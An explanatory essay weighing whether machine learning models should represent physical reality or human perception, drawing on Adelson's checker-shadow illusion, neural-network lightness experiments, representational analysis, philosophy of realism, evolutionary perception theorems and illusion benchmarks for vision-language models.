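# Whether a machine learning model should represent the world as it is or as humans perceive it

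## The question and the ideas it needs

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes out. As it learns to label photographs or continue a text, it gains information about the things in them, and its builders face the question of what that information should match. They can aim for a model that captures what is the case, whatever people see or think (the world target), or for one that matches how people see, sort or judge things (the human target). For a photograph of a chair in good light, both targets give the same answer. They give different answers where people see something other than what an instrument would measure, and where a model detects regularities for which people have no word. The question arises in philosophy and vision science as much as in computing, and vision science supplies a small, clear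 example.

### One picture, three questions

The checker-shadow picture, by the vision scientist Edward Adelson (1995), shows a cylinder casting a shadow across a checkerboard. The letter A marks a dark square in full light, and B marks a light square in the shadow. A looks much darker than B, but the two squares have identical pixel values.

Suppose someone puts three questions about this picture to a model.

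A and B have the same pixel value. A two-line program could confirm this from the image file without any information about boards or shadows.

A and B show tiles of different paint, A dark and B light. The image file doesn't record paint, so the answer depends on the scene the drawing depicts and on how light behaves. The Illusions Index's *Adelson's Checker-Shadow Illusion* points out that tile A would be darker than tile B on a real board under a real lamp, whereas here there is only a picture of a shadow.

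The answer to "Which square looks darker?" is A. This answer depends on a fact about viewers, so we can check it by asking them. A percept is how something looks, sounds or feels to a person, as opposed to what the person believes about it. Someone who has compared the pixel values believes that A and B match, but still perceives A as darker.

The second and third questions have the same answer for different reasons. A model that answers "A is darker" might be representing how dark the paint is or how dark it looks to viewers, and this picture alone is not enough to tell which.

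A little arithmetic explains how the pixels and the paint can disagree. The light that a matte surface sends to the eye, L, is the light falling on it, E, multiplied by the fraction that it reflects, R:

L = E × R

Say that 100 units of light fall on A, whose dark paint reflects 20% of it, and 40 units fall on B, whose pale paint reflects 50%. Both squares send out 20 units. An eye or a camera receives only those 20 units, and the amount of light falling on a square and the share its paint reflects can't be calculated from them without some assumption about what scenes are like. The Perceptual Science Group @ MIT, Adelson's laboratory, describes assumptions that human vision seems to rely on. One is that a check lighter than its neighbours probably has pale paint, even in shadow. Another is that shadows often have soft edges and paint usually has sharp ones, so vision largely ignores gradual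 changes in light.

"The world as it is" depends on which level of the world someone means. Light and paint are both physical, and instruments can measure both without relying on anyone's impressions, so a model that answers "same" and a model that answers "different" can both be right about the world. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features of Illusions?*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) found this ambiguity in an earlier test, which used a picture of cars that all cover the same area of the image. The test's makers scored "the same size" as the right answer to the question of which car is largest. But if the question is about cars on a street, the farthest one must be the largest, and a model that names it is right. In *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*, Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) ask the more general question of what world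 a world model should represent.

The other lesson is that the perception people call mistaken is an attempt to judge something real. Adelson's laboratory holds that the effect shows the success of the visual system, which measures light poorly but is good at working out what objects are like. In *Adelson's Checker-shadow illusion*, Bach tells readers who have just judged which square is brighter that they were sensibly judging the material.

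Experiments with artificial networks give this reading some support. Corney and Lotto (2007), in *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, trained fifty small networks to estimate reflectance, the share of light a surface reflects, in artificial scenes under uneven lighting. The training signal was the true reflectance, not human judgements. On a scale from 0 to 1, the networks overestimated the reflectance of a mid-grey patch by 0.36 against the darkest background and underestimated it by 0.17 against the lightest. People err in the same directions. Patel, Flachot and colleagues (2025), in *A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy is susceptible to lightness illusions*, trained a larger network on true reflectance and found that it reproduced most of the classic illusions they tested. The exceptions were White's illusion and a checkerboard figure,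 apparently a different one from Adelson's. According to York University's *How AI is helping York academics understand human vision*, the effect disappeared when the researchers instead trained the same system to clean up blurry or distorted images. So errors like ours can come from trying to estimate true reflectance with incomplete evidence, though this does not prove that our own errors have that cause.

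How closely do people track the paint? Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*, put a number on it. Their participants saw a computer-drawn scene with one patch in the shade and another in the light, and adjusted the lit patch until the two matched. Let r₁ be the reflectance of the shaded patch and rₘ the reflectance that the participant chooses. Let r₀ be the choice of someone who simply equates the light coming from the two patches. The measure, known as the Thouless ratio, is

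τ = (log rₘ − log r₀) / (log r₁ − log r₀)

A ratio of 1 means the participant matched the paint, and 0 means they matched the light. People averaged 0.32, while a network trained on true reflectance averaged 0.79. For example, suppose a shaded patch has a reflectance of 0.40 and the lit patch receives four times as much light. The lit patch would need a reflectance of 0.10 to match the light and 0.40 to match the paint. A ratio of 0.32 corresponds to choosing about 0.16, and a ratio of 0.79 to choosing about 0.30.

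People's answers in this experiment therefore fell between the light and the paint, nearer the light. The researchers suspect that the sparse, artificial scenes kept the human figure low. People and the network also relied on different evidence. When the researchers made the contrast between a patch and its immediate surroundings uninformative, the human average fell to 0.09, but the network's hardly moved because it mostly used shadows and shading. In these scenes, the right answer finally depends on the target. A model should give 0.16 if its target is human perception and 0.40 if its target is the world at the level of paint.

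Even the human figure depends on what the experimenter asks people to do. *Color constancy in real-world settings* reports that in older colour-matching studies, people came closer to the true surface when told to make two patches look as if they were cut from the same paper than when told to make them appear the same.

### Looking inside a network

The evidence so far consists of models' answers. To study what a model represents, researchers have to look at what happens between the input and the answer.

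A neural network takes in a list of numbers, such as the pixel values of an image, and passes it through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. During training, the network's output is compared with a desired output over many examples, and the weights are adjusted slightly to reduce the difference. The activation at a layer is the list of numbers computed there for one input. Flachot, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Deep neural models for color classification and color constancy*, built a small network for naming the colours of objects. Two of its layers have 250 units each, so the activation at each of those layers is a list of 250 numbers for each image.

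Nobody can interpret such a list by eye, so researchers use a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations. To test whether a network represents paint, a researcher collects several thousand pictures of tiles whose paint is known, runs each picture through the network and records the activation at one layer. Training the probe means finding a weight for each of the 250 numbers so that the weighted sum is high for light paint and low for dark. If the probe then sorts new pictures correctly, the layer carries information about paint in an easily accessible form. The probe has to be simple because a powerful classifier could work out the paint on its own from activations that held little more than raw pixel values, and researchers would learn nothing about the network from its success.

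A representation is a state inside a system that varies with some feature of the world and that the system uses in its processing. A probe tests whether a state varies with the feature. To test whether the network uses that state, researchers can change the activation along the direction the probe found and see whether the network's output changes accordingly.

The choice of pictures also matters. In ordinary photographs, tiles with dark paint also look dark, so a probe trained on paint and a probe trained on people's answers would be nearly identical. *MindSet* (2024), a toolbox for running psychological experiments on neural networks, uses Adelson's picture to distinguish at least two of the candidates. It uses a decoder, much like a probe, that is trained to give the value of the pixel marked by an arrow. Testers place the arrow at different positions across the board. If the decoder gives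 a lower value on A than on B, where the pixels are identical, the network counts as subject to the illusion. That result would mean that the network's processing had moved away from pixel values, but not whether it had moved towards the paint or the human percept, since A is darker than B in both.

A probe looks for one feature that the researcher has named in advance. To compare two whole systems, such as a network and a person, researchers more often use tables of pairwise differences. They show both systems the same items and record how differently each system responds to the two items in every pair. For a network, this difference is the distance between two activations, while for a person it may be a rating of how different two pictures look. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* describes the simplest version, in which the items label both the rows and the columns, and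 the diagonal is zero because an item does not differ from itself. Researchers then correlate the two tables.

Suppose the same board has a third tile, C, with light paint in full light, so that it reflects 50% of 100 units. The last column below gives invented human ratings of how different the tiles look, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Pair | Difference in light | Difference in paint | Rated difference (invented) |
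|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0 | 0.3 | 6 |
| A and C | 30 | 0.3 | 7 |
| B and C | 30 | 0 | 1 |

The paint column correlates with the ratings at 0.99 and the light column at −0.36, so on these three tiles a network whose activations followed the paint would match the human ratings much more closely than one whose activations followed the light. Without B, the only tile in shadow, this difference would disappear, because both networks would separate A from C, as people do.

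The method works even though the columns use different units. *Multi-voxel pattern analysis for developmental cognitive neuroscientists* likens it to comparing the layouts of Madison, Wisconsin, and São Paulo, which is possible even though one city is far larger. The method also removes the need to decide which unit in a network corresponds to which neuron in a brain, which *Representational geometry* describes as difficult and usually requiring separate data. Researchers can therefore compare very different systems. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes a well-known early case in which researchers showed the same pictures of objects to monkeys with electrodes in their brains and to people in a scanner, and found similar tables in a visual area that both species have. Representational alignment is the degree to which two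 systems treat the same pairs of things as similar or different. A high score means that the two systems agree about the items on the list, but both may be wrong.

### Where the choice arises

Builders can choose between the world target and the human target at three points, and their choice at one point does not determine their choice at the others.

The training signal is whatever the training procedure compares the model's output with. In the lightness experiment of 2026, it was the true reflectance at every pixel, which the rendering software supplied, so the signal had the world target. Muttenthaler and colleagues describe work with the human target, in which researchers adjust vision models until their outputs match people's choices of which picture is the odd one out. Some signals mix the two targets. The colour-naming networks of 2022 had to identify which of 1,600 standard colour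 samples, the Munsell chips, covered an object. Which chip it was is a fact about the surface, but people designed the set of chips and tried to make the colours look evenly spaced to the human eye.

A model's internal representation is what it computes on the way to its output. The same colour study shows that a training signal can constrain this representation only loosely. Networks of several designs learned from the same kind of images and labels, and all named surface colours very accurately. The simplest design arranged colours internally along the three dimensions of human colour vision, while the ResNets, a more elaborate family of designs, used a more complex arrangement unlike the human one.

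The report is the model's answer to its user. A single model can report the world as it is in response to one question and as humans perceive it in response to the next. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, found that current models that take both pictures and text usually gave the physically correct answer about illusion figures when asked what is actually there, and often gave the illusory one when asked how the picture looks.

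Suppose a paint company trains a network on reflectances measured with an instrument, then designs its app to tell customers how a colour will look on their wall, beside their carpet, in the evening. The company has chosen the world target for the training signal and the human target for the report. Those choices don't determine what the network represents in between. It might compute the paint's reflectance and then work out what a customer would see, or it might have found a shortcut that predicts the customer's impression without representing the paint.

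The choice matters for explaining models because explanations must use concepts people understand. To explain a network's answer, a researcher must connect its activations to words like "shadow" or "dark", and how well this works depends on whether the network's variables correspond to such words. The choice also matters for alignment, the effort to get AI systems to pursue what people want, because people state their wishes in terms of the world as they see it. Shinozaki and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about "the larger red circle" in a picture where two circles are the same size but one looks larger. A model limited to the measured sizes could not identify which circle the person meant, but a model that represented how the circles look to people could. When the user asks such a model what it has found or done, its reply may describe either what is true or what the user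 would have concluded by looking.

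## What "the world as it is" can mean

As the checkerboard showed, the world target does not settle whether a model should capture the light or the paint. Researchers who build "world models", which predict how an environment will change, also disagree about what makes one good. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 works, describes vision researchers who judge a world model by how realistic its video frames look. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to earn rewards, judge it by whether it improves performance on a task. Philosophers have argued about this for much longer. Some hold that the world has its own structure, which a good model reproduces, and others that a good model is one that serves its user.

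### Copying and representing

Many useful scientific models don't resemble their targets, although resemblance is the simplest standard for a model. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of counter on a checkerboard and moved each counter that had too few neighbours of its own kind. The counters ended up in separate blocks even when the rule let each one stay beside a good many neighbours of the other kind. No city is much like this board, since moving house costs money and institutions discriminate. Yet the board supports the true conclusion that fairly weak preferences for similar neighbours can make a city prone to segregation.

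Similarly, a colour negative looks less like its subject than an ordinary print does, but anyone who knows that the colours are inverted can work out the same facts from either. On this account, a model represents its target if there is a key that turns facts about the model into true claims about the target. This suits neural networks, because a network that recognises skin cancer does so with lists of numbers, which don't look like moles or anything else.

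But someone with enough freedom in choosing the key could read almost any facts out of almost any numbers. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate this with a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in a brain or a network becomes active whenever a dog is in view, and sometimes when a horse is in view at dusk. The state might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong at dusk, or it might represent dogs-or-horses-at-dusk and never be wrong. The correlations are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell which is right. Landau and Keren look for the answer in the state's function, meaning what later parts of the system do with it and which successes led evolution or training to preserve it. If the rest of the system uses the state to decide whether to throw a stick, then responding to a horse is a mistake. So even a modest world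 target, such as representing dogs correctly, depends partly on what the system does.

### Does nature supply the categories?

Metaphysical realism, as Bosch and colleagues describe it, holds that the world has a single structure, independent of any observer, and that an observer can find it. The view offers an attractive explanation of why systems that learn separately end up with similar descriptions: they are describing the same thing. The Platonic representation hypothesis applies this idea to AI models. An ontology is the set of variables and categories that a person or model uses to describe the world. A realist of this kind thinks that one ontology is the right one.

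Hilary Putnam's objection, in *The Many Faces of Realism* (1987), is that the question of what objects there are has an answer only within some scheme of description. He called this position internal realism. In a world that contains only three individuals, most people would count three objects. A logician who treats every combination of objects as a further object would count seven: the three individuals, three pairs and the trio. Neither has overlooked anything. The answer is still not arbitrary, because once the logician has said what counts as an object, only seven is correct.

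A realist can reply that the two counts are ways of describing the same structure, since anyone who counts three can express the logician's claims by talking about groups of marbles. This reply works for marbles because the translation is easy to write down, but it helps less with a network whose variables nobody knows how to translate.

Nelson Goodman raised a different problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before a chosen future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two rules imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

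Whether a color word needs a date in its definition depends on which words a speaker starts with. Let "bleen" be the reverse of "grue", blue if someone examines the thing before the date and green otherwise. A speaker who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define "green", so the date alone is not a reason to reject "grue". Goodman's own answer was that we trust "green" because of its long record of use in successful predictions. A network's training data likewise fit many rules that give different answers for new cases. Which rule the network follows in those cases depends on its inductive bias, its tendency to extrapolate in one way and not another.

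Perhaps science can identify the right categories. In "Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man" (1962), Wilfrid Sellars contrasted two images of the world. The manifest image contains people, tables and an ice cube that is pink all the way through. People have refined this image over centuries by careful observation, but it does not explain what they observe by postulating things too small to see. The scientific image does so by postulating particles, none of which is pink. Sellars thought science was the authority on what exists, but he also thought that persons, with their intentions and obligations, had to be joined to the scientific image rather than replaced by it. A world target could mean either image. The reflectance networks trained on "the truth" in the lightness experiments had a target somewhere in between, because reflectance is a measurable physical quantity but belongs to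 surfaces, which fundamental physics does not need to postulate.

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) offers a test for things like surfaces that do not appear in the most basic description. A pattern is real if it allows a description of the data that is shorter than listing every element. Take a picture made of 900 black or white dots. Listing them all takes 900 bits. If the picture consists of regular stripes, with a fraction q of the dots flipped at random, it is enough to describe the stripes, which takes very little, and then the errors, which take about

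900 × [−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)] bits.

With 1% of the dots flipped, that is about 73 bits. With 25% flipped, it is about 730 bits, which is still a saving. With half flipped, neither the saving nor the pattern remains.

Dennett's best-known example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a simple rule about their neighbours. One arrangement of five live cells, the glider, regains its shape every four steps, one square further along the diagonal. Someone who thinks in gliders can predict the grid far faster than someone who computes every cell, but will occasionally be wrong when a glider hits something. Dennett accepted that two people could find different patterns in the same data, one cruder but easier to use, and that both people could predict successfully. Each pattern would be real, in that anyone who ignored it would lose money betting against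 someone who used it, and the data would not determine which of the two to adopt.

### Prediction and the orbit experiment

Since Dennett's test rewards successful prediction, it is natural to ask whether prediction could be the whole standard. Planets are a good case to try it on, because two famous descriptions of their motion both predict well. Johannes Kepler described the paths as ellipses. Isaac Newton derived those paths from a force that acts between any two bodies,

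F = G m₁ m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on planetary trajectories. According to a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), the network was about the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and was trained on 20 billion tokens, the small units that such networks process. It predicted trajectories very accurately.

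The researchers then gave the network a few examples of a new task, predicting the force on a planet, and examined how it extrapolated. They call this test an inductive bias probe. If the network had organised its predictions around Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough, because the force would follow from what it was already computing. Its force predictions were wrong. Symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, produced a force law that made no physical sense.

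A model can predict very well without learning anything like the law that governs what it predicts. The network got the positions right, so it met the world target if that target only means predicting where the planet will be. The researchers also chose which law to test for, and physics has other formulations. William Rowan Hamilton's, for example, starts from energy and momentum instead of force, and a network built around those variables would be no less correct. But forces follow from Hamilton's equations by a short calculation, so such a network should have had a good start on the new task. The nonsensical formula suggests that this network had no compact alternative, although Vafa and colleagues leave open what its bias was towards.

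The gap between fitting the paths and knowing the law becomes obvious when something changes. For a planet on a circular orbit of radius a around a star of mass M, Newton's law gives a period of

T = 2π √(a³ / GM).

A planet at the Earth's distance from a star twice as heavy as the Sun would have a year of about 258 days instead of 365. Someone who had only fitted an ellipse to the Earth's past positions could not work this out. An intervention is a change that someone makes to one part of a system from outside. A causal model predicts the effects of interventions as well as what normally happens.

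This is a stricter standard than prediction, and it gives the realist a better answer to Goodman. Emeralds are green because of traces of chromium or vanadium in the crystal, and leaving a stone in the ground until a certain date doesn't change those traces. Networks sometimes meet the standard on a small scale. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) discusses a network that other researchers trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network developed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered that representation, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training data.

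### The argument that fitness beats truth

Pragmatists would judge a model by its usefulness. In an example from Bosch and colleagues, a hunting tiger needs to represent where its prey is and what it can do about it, and a simulation of every particle would be no help. A bat and a bee can represent the world differently without either being less correct, because they live differently. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman, with Manish Singh, Chetan Prakash and others, has pushed this idea much further. They argue that evolution drives accurate perception to extinction, and that what people see resembles reality about as much as a desktop icon resembles the circuits of the computer. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, set out the argument mathematically:

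1. An animal has no direct access to the state of the world, w. It receives a sensory signal, x, which several states could have caused.
2. Each state has a fitness value, f(w), which is its benefit to this animal, in its present condition, for the kind of action it is about to take.
3. Natural selection favours whichever strategy collects more fitness, and accuracy matters only as far as it helps with that.
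4. Fitness seldom rises steadily with the quantity of anything. An animal can die of too little water or of too much.
5. An animal that goes straight for expected fitness will therefore usually outcompete one that first estimates the true state and then acts on the estimate.

A worked example illustrates the fourth premise. Suppose a resource is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100, and a quantity r has a payoff of 50 − |r − 50|, which is highest at 50. An animal must choose between two patches using only two percepts. If the percepts are "low" (below 50) and "high" (above 50), both have an average payoff of 25, so the animal does no better than choosing at random. If they are "near 50" (between 25 and 75) and "far from 50", the average payoffs are 37.5 and 12.5. At least one of the two patches will look "near" three times out of four, so the animal can average 0.75 × 37.5 + 0.25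 × 12.5 = 31.25. The animal therefore does better with percepts that group very small amounts with very large ones than with percepts that keep quantities in order.

The theorem itself compares something else. It gives two animals the same signals and lets them decide differently. The "Truth" animal finds the most probable state behind each signal and chooses the signal whose most probable state has the highest fitness. The "Fitness-only" animal chooses the signal with the highest average fitness,

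F(x) = Σ f(w) P(w | x),

where the sum runs over all the states that could lie behind x. Prakash and colleagues illustrate this with three foods worth 20, 4 and 3, the most valuable being the rarest. One signal most probably comes from the food worth 4, and the other from the food worth 3. The Truth animal picks the first signal and averages 5. But the second signal has a one-in-five chance of coming from the food worth 20, so it averages 6.6, and the Fitness-only animal picks it. The theorem states that, over all possible fitness functions and prior probabilities, Fitness-only strictly dominates with a probability of at least (|X| − 3)/(|X| − 1), where |X| is the number of possible signals. That is one third for four signals and 98% for a hundred.

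These results do not show that perception hides reality. The Fitness-only animal computes its average from P(w | x), the probabilities of the true states of the world, so it uses more information about the world than its rival, which keeps only the most likely state. The rival loses in the food example because it ignores uncertainty. The 98% figure also depends on the proof treating every pairing of the two animals' favourite signals as equally likely. Where payoffs vary smoothly, a signal whose most likely source is nutritious will tend to have a high average, so the two animals will agree more often. Even the percept "near 50" has factual content, since it is true of a patch with 60 units and false of one with 90.

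Prakash and colleagues might accept some of this, because they grant only for the sake of argument that perception infers states of an objective world. They think it is a mistake to describe reality in the vocabulary of human perception, as this framework does.

### What happens when goals change

In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (2022), Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues accept that selection rewards only fitness, but object that the earlier simulations gave each creature a single task. They imagine a frog that lays its eggs in moderately salty pools but finds the best food in fresh ones. Percepts that suit egg-laying would not help the frog find food.

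We can show this by giving the animal in the resource example a second goal with a payoff of (100 − r)/2, so less of the resource is always better. The animal still chooses between two patches, and it knows which goal it currently has.

| Percepts | Average payoff when 50 is best | Average payoff when 0 is best |
|---|---|---|
| Low, high | 25 | 31.25 |
| Near 50, far from 50 | 31.25 | 25 |
| Four equal bands from 0 to 100 | 31.25 | 32.8 |

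Each pair of percepts is useless for one of the goals. Four bands do well on both because they let the animal perceive roughly how much there is.

In the simulations, a resource came in eleven quantities and each creature saw every quantity as red or green. A colouring counted as veridical if it preserved order, so that all the red quantities lay on one side of all the green ones. Only about 1% of the possible colourings met this condition. Populations of 1,000 creatures evolved for 1,500 generations, and the researchers ran 1,000 simulations for each number of tasks. With one task, a veridical colouring became the most common in 8% of runs, mostly where the payoffs happened to favour one end of the scale. This share rose to 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. The variety of the tasks mattered as much as their number. Two tasks with almost no overlap in their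 payoffs were enough to produce veridical colourings in every run.

The result depends on a creature perceiving things the same way whatever it currently wants. If wanting food changed how the water looked, the frog could have a different useful but inaccurate way of seeing for each goal. Berke and colleagues cite visual illusions as evidence that perception doesn't change with goals in this way, and the checker-shadow illusion is a good example. Psychologists still dispute how far perception is independent of goals. The simulations also assume that similar quantities have similar payoffs, and a creature with more perceptual dimensions than tasks could still have specialised perception. Berke and colleagues accept that Hoffman's theory might fit a dung beetle.

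Prakash and colleagues had claimed that their theorem also covers changing fitness functions, because Fitness-only has the advantage at every moment. That is compatible with Berke's result, since the theorem compares ways of using a fixed set of signals, whereas the simulations test which signals are worth having when the use keeps changing. *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness* (Prakash, Fields and colleagues, 2020) raises a more basic objection. It argues that physical variables are themselves the results of observers' measurements. If so, the scale of eleven quantities is one more human description, and a creature that preserves its order has matched that description. The simulations can't refute this, because someone had to choose a scale before running them.

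### Theorems about competent agents

Two theorems support a similar conclusion for artificial agents, meaning systems that choose actions to bring about outcomes. Richens and Everitt consider an agent that observes part of its environment and makes a decision. The agent's success depends on both the decision and the environment. Someone then changes the environment, for instance by fixing one variable at some value or adding noise to another. Suppose the agent is told of each change and still decides as well as possible. Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all such tasks, one can work out from the agent's decisions alone the causal relations and probabilities of every variable that influences its success.

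A simplified case shows how decisions can reveal a causal model. Suppose a doctor should treat patients whenever they are more likely than not to have a disease, and a fraction p of ordinary patients have it. She then works in wards where a share q of the patients have been exposed and certainly caught it, while the rest have it at the ordinary rate. The chance of disease is now q + (1 − q)p. If she decides perfectly and starts to treat at q = 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, so an observer can work out that p is 0.2. The proof finds such switching points for many mixtures of interventions and uses them to solve for the whole causal model. If the agent's decisions are slightly worse than the best possible, the errors in the recovered model grow in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal links may be missed.

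Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, vary the goals instead. Their agent pursues sequences of up to n sub-goals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From its choices, an observer can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to another given state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

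The method is to offer the agent either-or goals and see which half it pursues. For example, the goal might be that a lever opens a door either on at most k of 100 pulls or on more than k, with a first move that commits the agent to one or the other. If it chooses "more" when k is 30 and "at most" when k is 40, the lever probably works between 30% and 40% of the time. For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error in this estimate is about 0.11 for sequences of 51 sub-goals and 0.03 for sequences of 501. The bound is loose for rare events. With P = 0.001 and 51 sub-goals, the permitted error is more than six times P, so a competent agent may have almost no information about unlikely outcomes. The researchers also show that an agent whose goals are all one step away can make optimal choices whatever the probabilities are, so such an agent need not have a world model.

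The reason is much the same as in the frog's case. A shortcut that suits one goal or environment fails in another, whereas information about how the environment behaves works across all of them. The orbit network fits this explanation loosely, because it was trained to answer only one kind of question.

Both theorems have demanding conditions. The 2024 result requires good decisions after interventions on every environment variable, and it covers only decisions that do not themselves affect the environment. The 2025 result assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, whose laws stay the same and in which every state can be reached from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses the assumption of full visibility. Real agents fail completely at some goals, and for such agents the 2025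 theorem guarantees nothing. Richens and colleagues still recovered an accurate model from agents like that in a small test with 20 states and 5 actions. They note that the theorem shows that the agent's behaviour encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. The encoded information may therefore not count as a representation.

The most important condition for the world target is that both proofs begin with a list of variables or states that the researchers supplied. The theorems establish that a competent agent has the right probabilities for the items on that list, but not that the agent divides up the world in the same way.

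This still allows more than one description of the checkerboard. A tile can be described by the light falling on it (E) and its reflectance (R), or by the light falling on it and the light leaving it (L). Since L = E × R, each description can be calculated from the other as long as some light is falling, so an agent that is competent in one has the information for both. The first description is somewhat better for predicting the effects of interventions, because dimming the lamp changes only the light falling on the tile and repainting changes only its reflectance. In the second description, dimming the lamp changes both numbers. But this advantage depends on the agent being able to change the lighting or the paint.

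These points are compatible with a limited realism. A model that gives the dark tile a reflectance of 50% is wrong regardless of what anyone wants or perceives, and translating it into other variables doesn't correct the error. An agent that relies on it will eventually choose badly when the lighting or the task changes. But the facts don't determine which variables a model should use. Two models can describe the board differently and both be right, so to choose between them we have to specify which changes and goals the model should be able to handle.

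## What "as humans perceive it" can mean

If the facts don't determine which variables a model should use, we could give it the ones people use. But people do several different things with a picture, and a model could match them on one without matching them on the others.

When someone sees a photograph of a husky for a fifth of a second, their percept is how the animal looks to them. A similarity judgement is an answer about how alike two things are, and most people would probably find a husky more like a wolf than like a pug. A concept is a category that people sort things into. The concept "dog" includes the husky and the pug but not the wolf, so it groups the animals differently from the similarity judgement. A belief is what the person takes to be the case, and after such a short look they may believe that they saw a wolf. If so, a model that matches their belief will answer "wolf",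 while a model that shares their concept and applies it correctly will answer "dog".

Percepts and beliefs can differ too. Someone who has measured the two squares on Adelson's checkerboard believes they are the same shade but still sees them as different. Without measuring, people find it hard to distinguish what they see from what is there. Shinozaki and colleagues asked 52 people how illusion figures looked and what the figures actually contained, telling them to disregard appearances for the second question. For 37.5% of the illusion images, the most common answer to the second question was wrong.

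### Whose perception?

In February 2015 people argued online about the colours of a dress in a photograph. When Rosa Lafer-Sousa, Katherine Hermann and Bevil Conway asked 1,401 people what colours they saw, 57% said blue and black, 30% white and gold, and 11% blue and brown. As with the checkerboard, what people saw probably depended on what they assumed about the lighting. Viewers who took the dress to be in bluish shadow tended to see white cloth. The real dress was blue and black, so the largest group was right about the dye, but a model built to match "the human percept" could still match only one group of viewers.

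The strength of an illusion may also depend on where people live. In the Müller-Lyer figure, two equal lines look unequal because one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that open outwards. In the 1960s Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits measured the effect in more than a dozen societies. They found a strong illusion among residents of Evanston, Illinois, and almost none among San foragers in the Kalahari. They suggested that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to read angles like these as signs of depth. Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone disputed this explanation in 2025, partly because other animals also seem to see the illusion.

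Concepts differ between languages. Russian has no single everyday word for blue, but uses *goluboy* for light blues and *siniy* for dark ones. In 2007 Jonathan Winawer, Lera Boroditsky and colleagues showed people one blue square above two others and asked which of the lower two matched it. Russian speakers answered faster when the lower squares had different Russian names, and English speakers showed no such advantage. The advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers had to rehearse a string of digits, which occupied the language system. So a person's concepts can affect how quickly they compare colours, but this doesn't show that Russian speakers see different colours.

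People disagree about similarity as well. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a test in which people pick which of two distorted image patches is closer to an original. Human consistency on this test is 83%, so 83% is a more sensible ceiling for a model than 100%. Another test in the paper compares a model's probabilities with the share of people who chose each label for a small, ambiguous photograph. If 70% of people see a cat and 30% see a dog, the best answer is 70% cat and 30% dog.

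*Computer vision is badly defined*, an essay by a vision scientist who worked on self-driving cars, goes further and argues that what people see often varies and is hard to specify even for one person, so it isn't clear what "accuracy" would mean for many of the judgements that drivers rely on. It proposes asking whether a label helps to guide behaviour.

Most tests use either the majority's answer or a textbook's description as the standard for what humans perceive, and the two can disagree. Shinozaki and colleagues drew a version of the Ponzo illusion, in which converging lines should make one of two equal bars look longer. Only 28.9% of their participants saw a difference, so the researchers dropped the picture. If they had relied on the textbook, they would have penalised a model for agreeing with most viewers.

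### What illusion tests count as right

Recent tests of vision-language models, which take pictures and text, differ in what they score as a right answer.

One approach is to score models only on the physical facts. *Can LVLMs Uncover the Truth Behind Visual Illusions?* (Zhao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses 650 unedited photographs that mislead people at first glance. One shows a van with a grey convertible painted on its side, and a model is marked correct if it says the scene contains no real grey convertible. On more than 3,000 questions, the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 61.39% and GPT-5.5 scored 59.22%.

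When the researchers asked the models only to describe each picture, roughly 30% to 60% of the answers, depending on the model, favoured neither the illusion nor the truth. Most of these descriptions left out the confusing part of the scene. A model can therefore fail to represent the world as it is without getting any closer to how humans perceive it.

*Seeing Is Believing?* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also bases the right answer on what the picture contains, but people can answer its questions after a careful look. One picture shows a hand with six fingers, which models often count as five. People averaged 93.30% on the 1,004 multiple-choice questions, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 69.23%. On this test, people's considered beliefs mostly match the facts, and the models' answers often differ from both. Some questions are weak, however. GPT-4 Turbo scored 87.95% on the motion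 illusions when given only the text.

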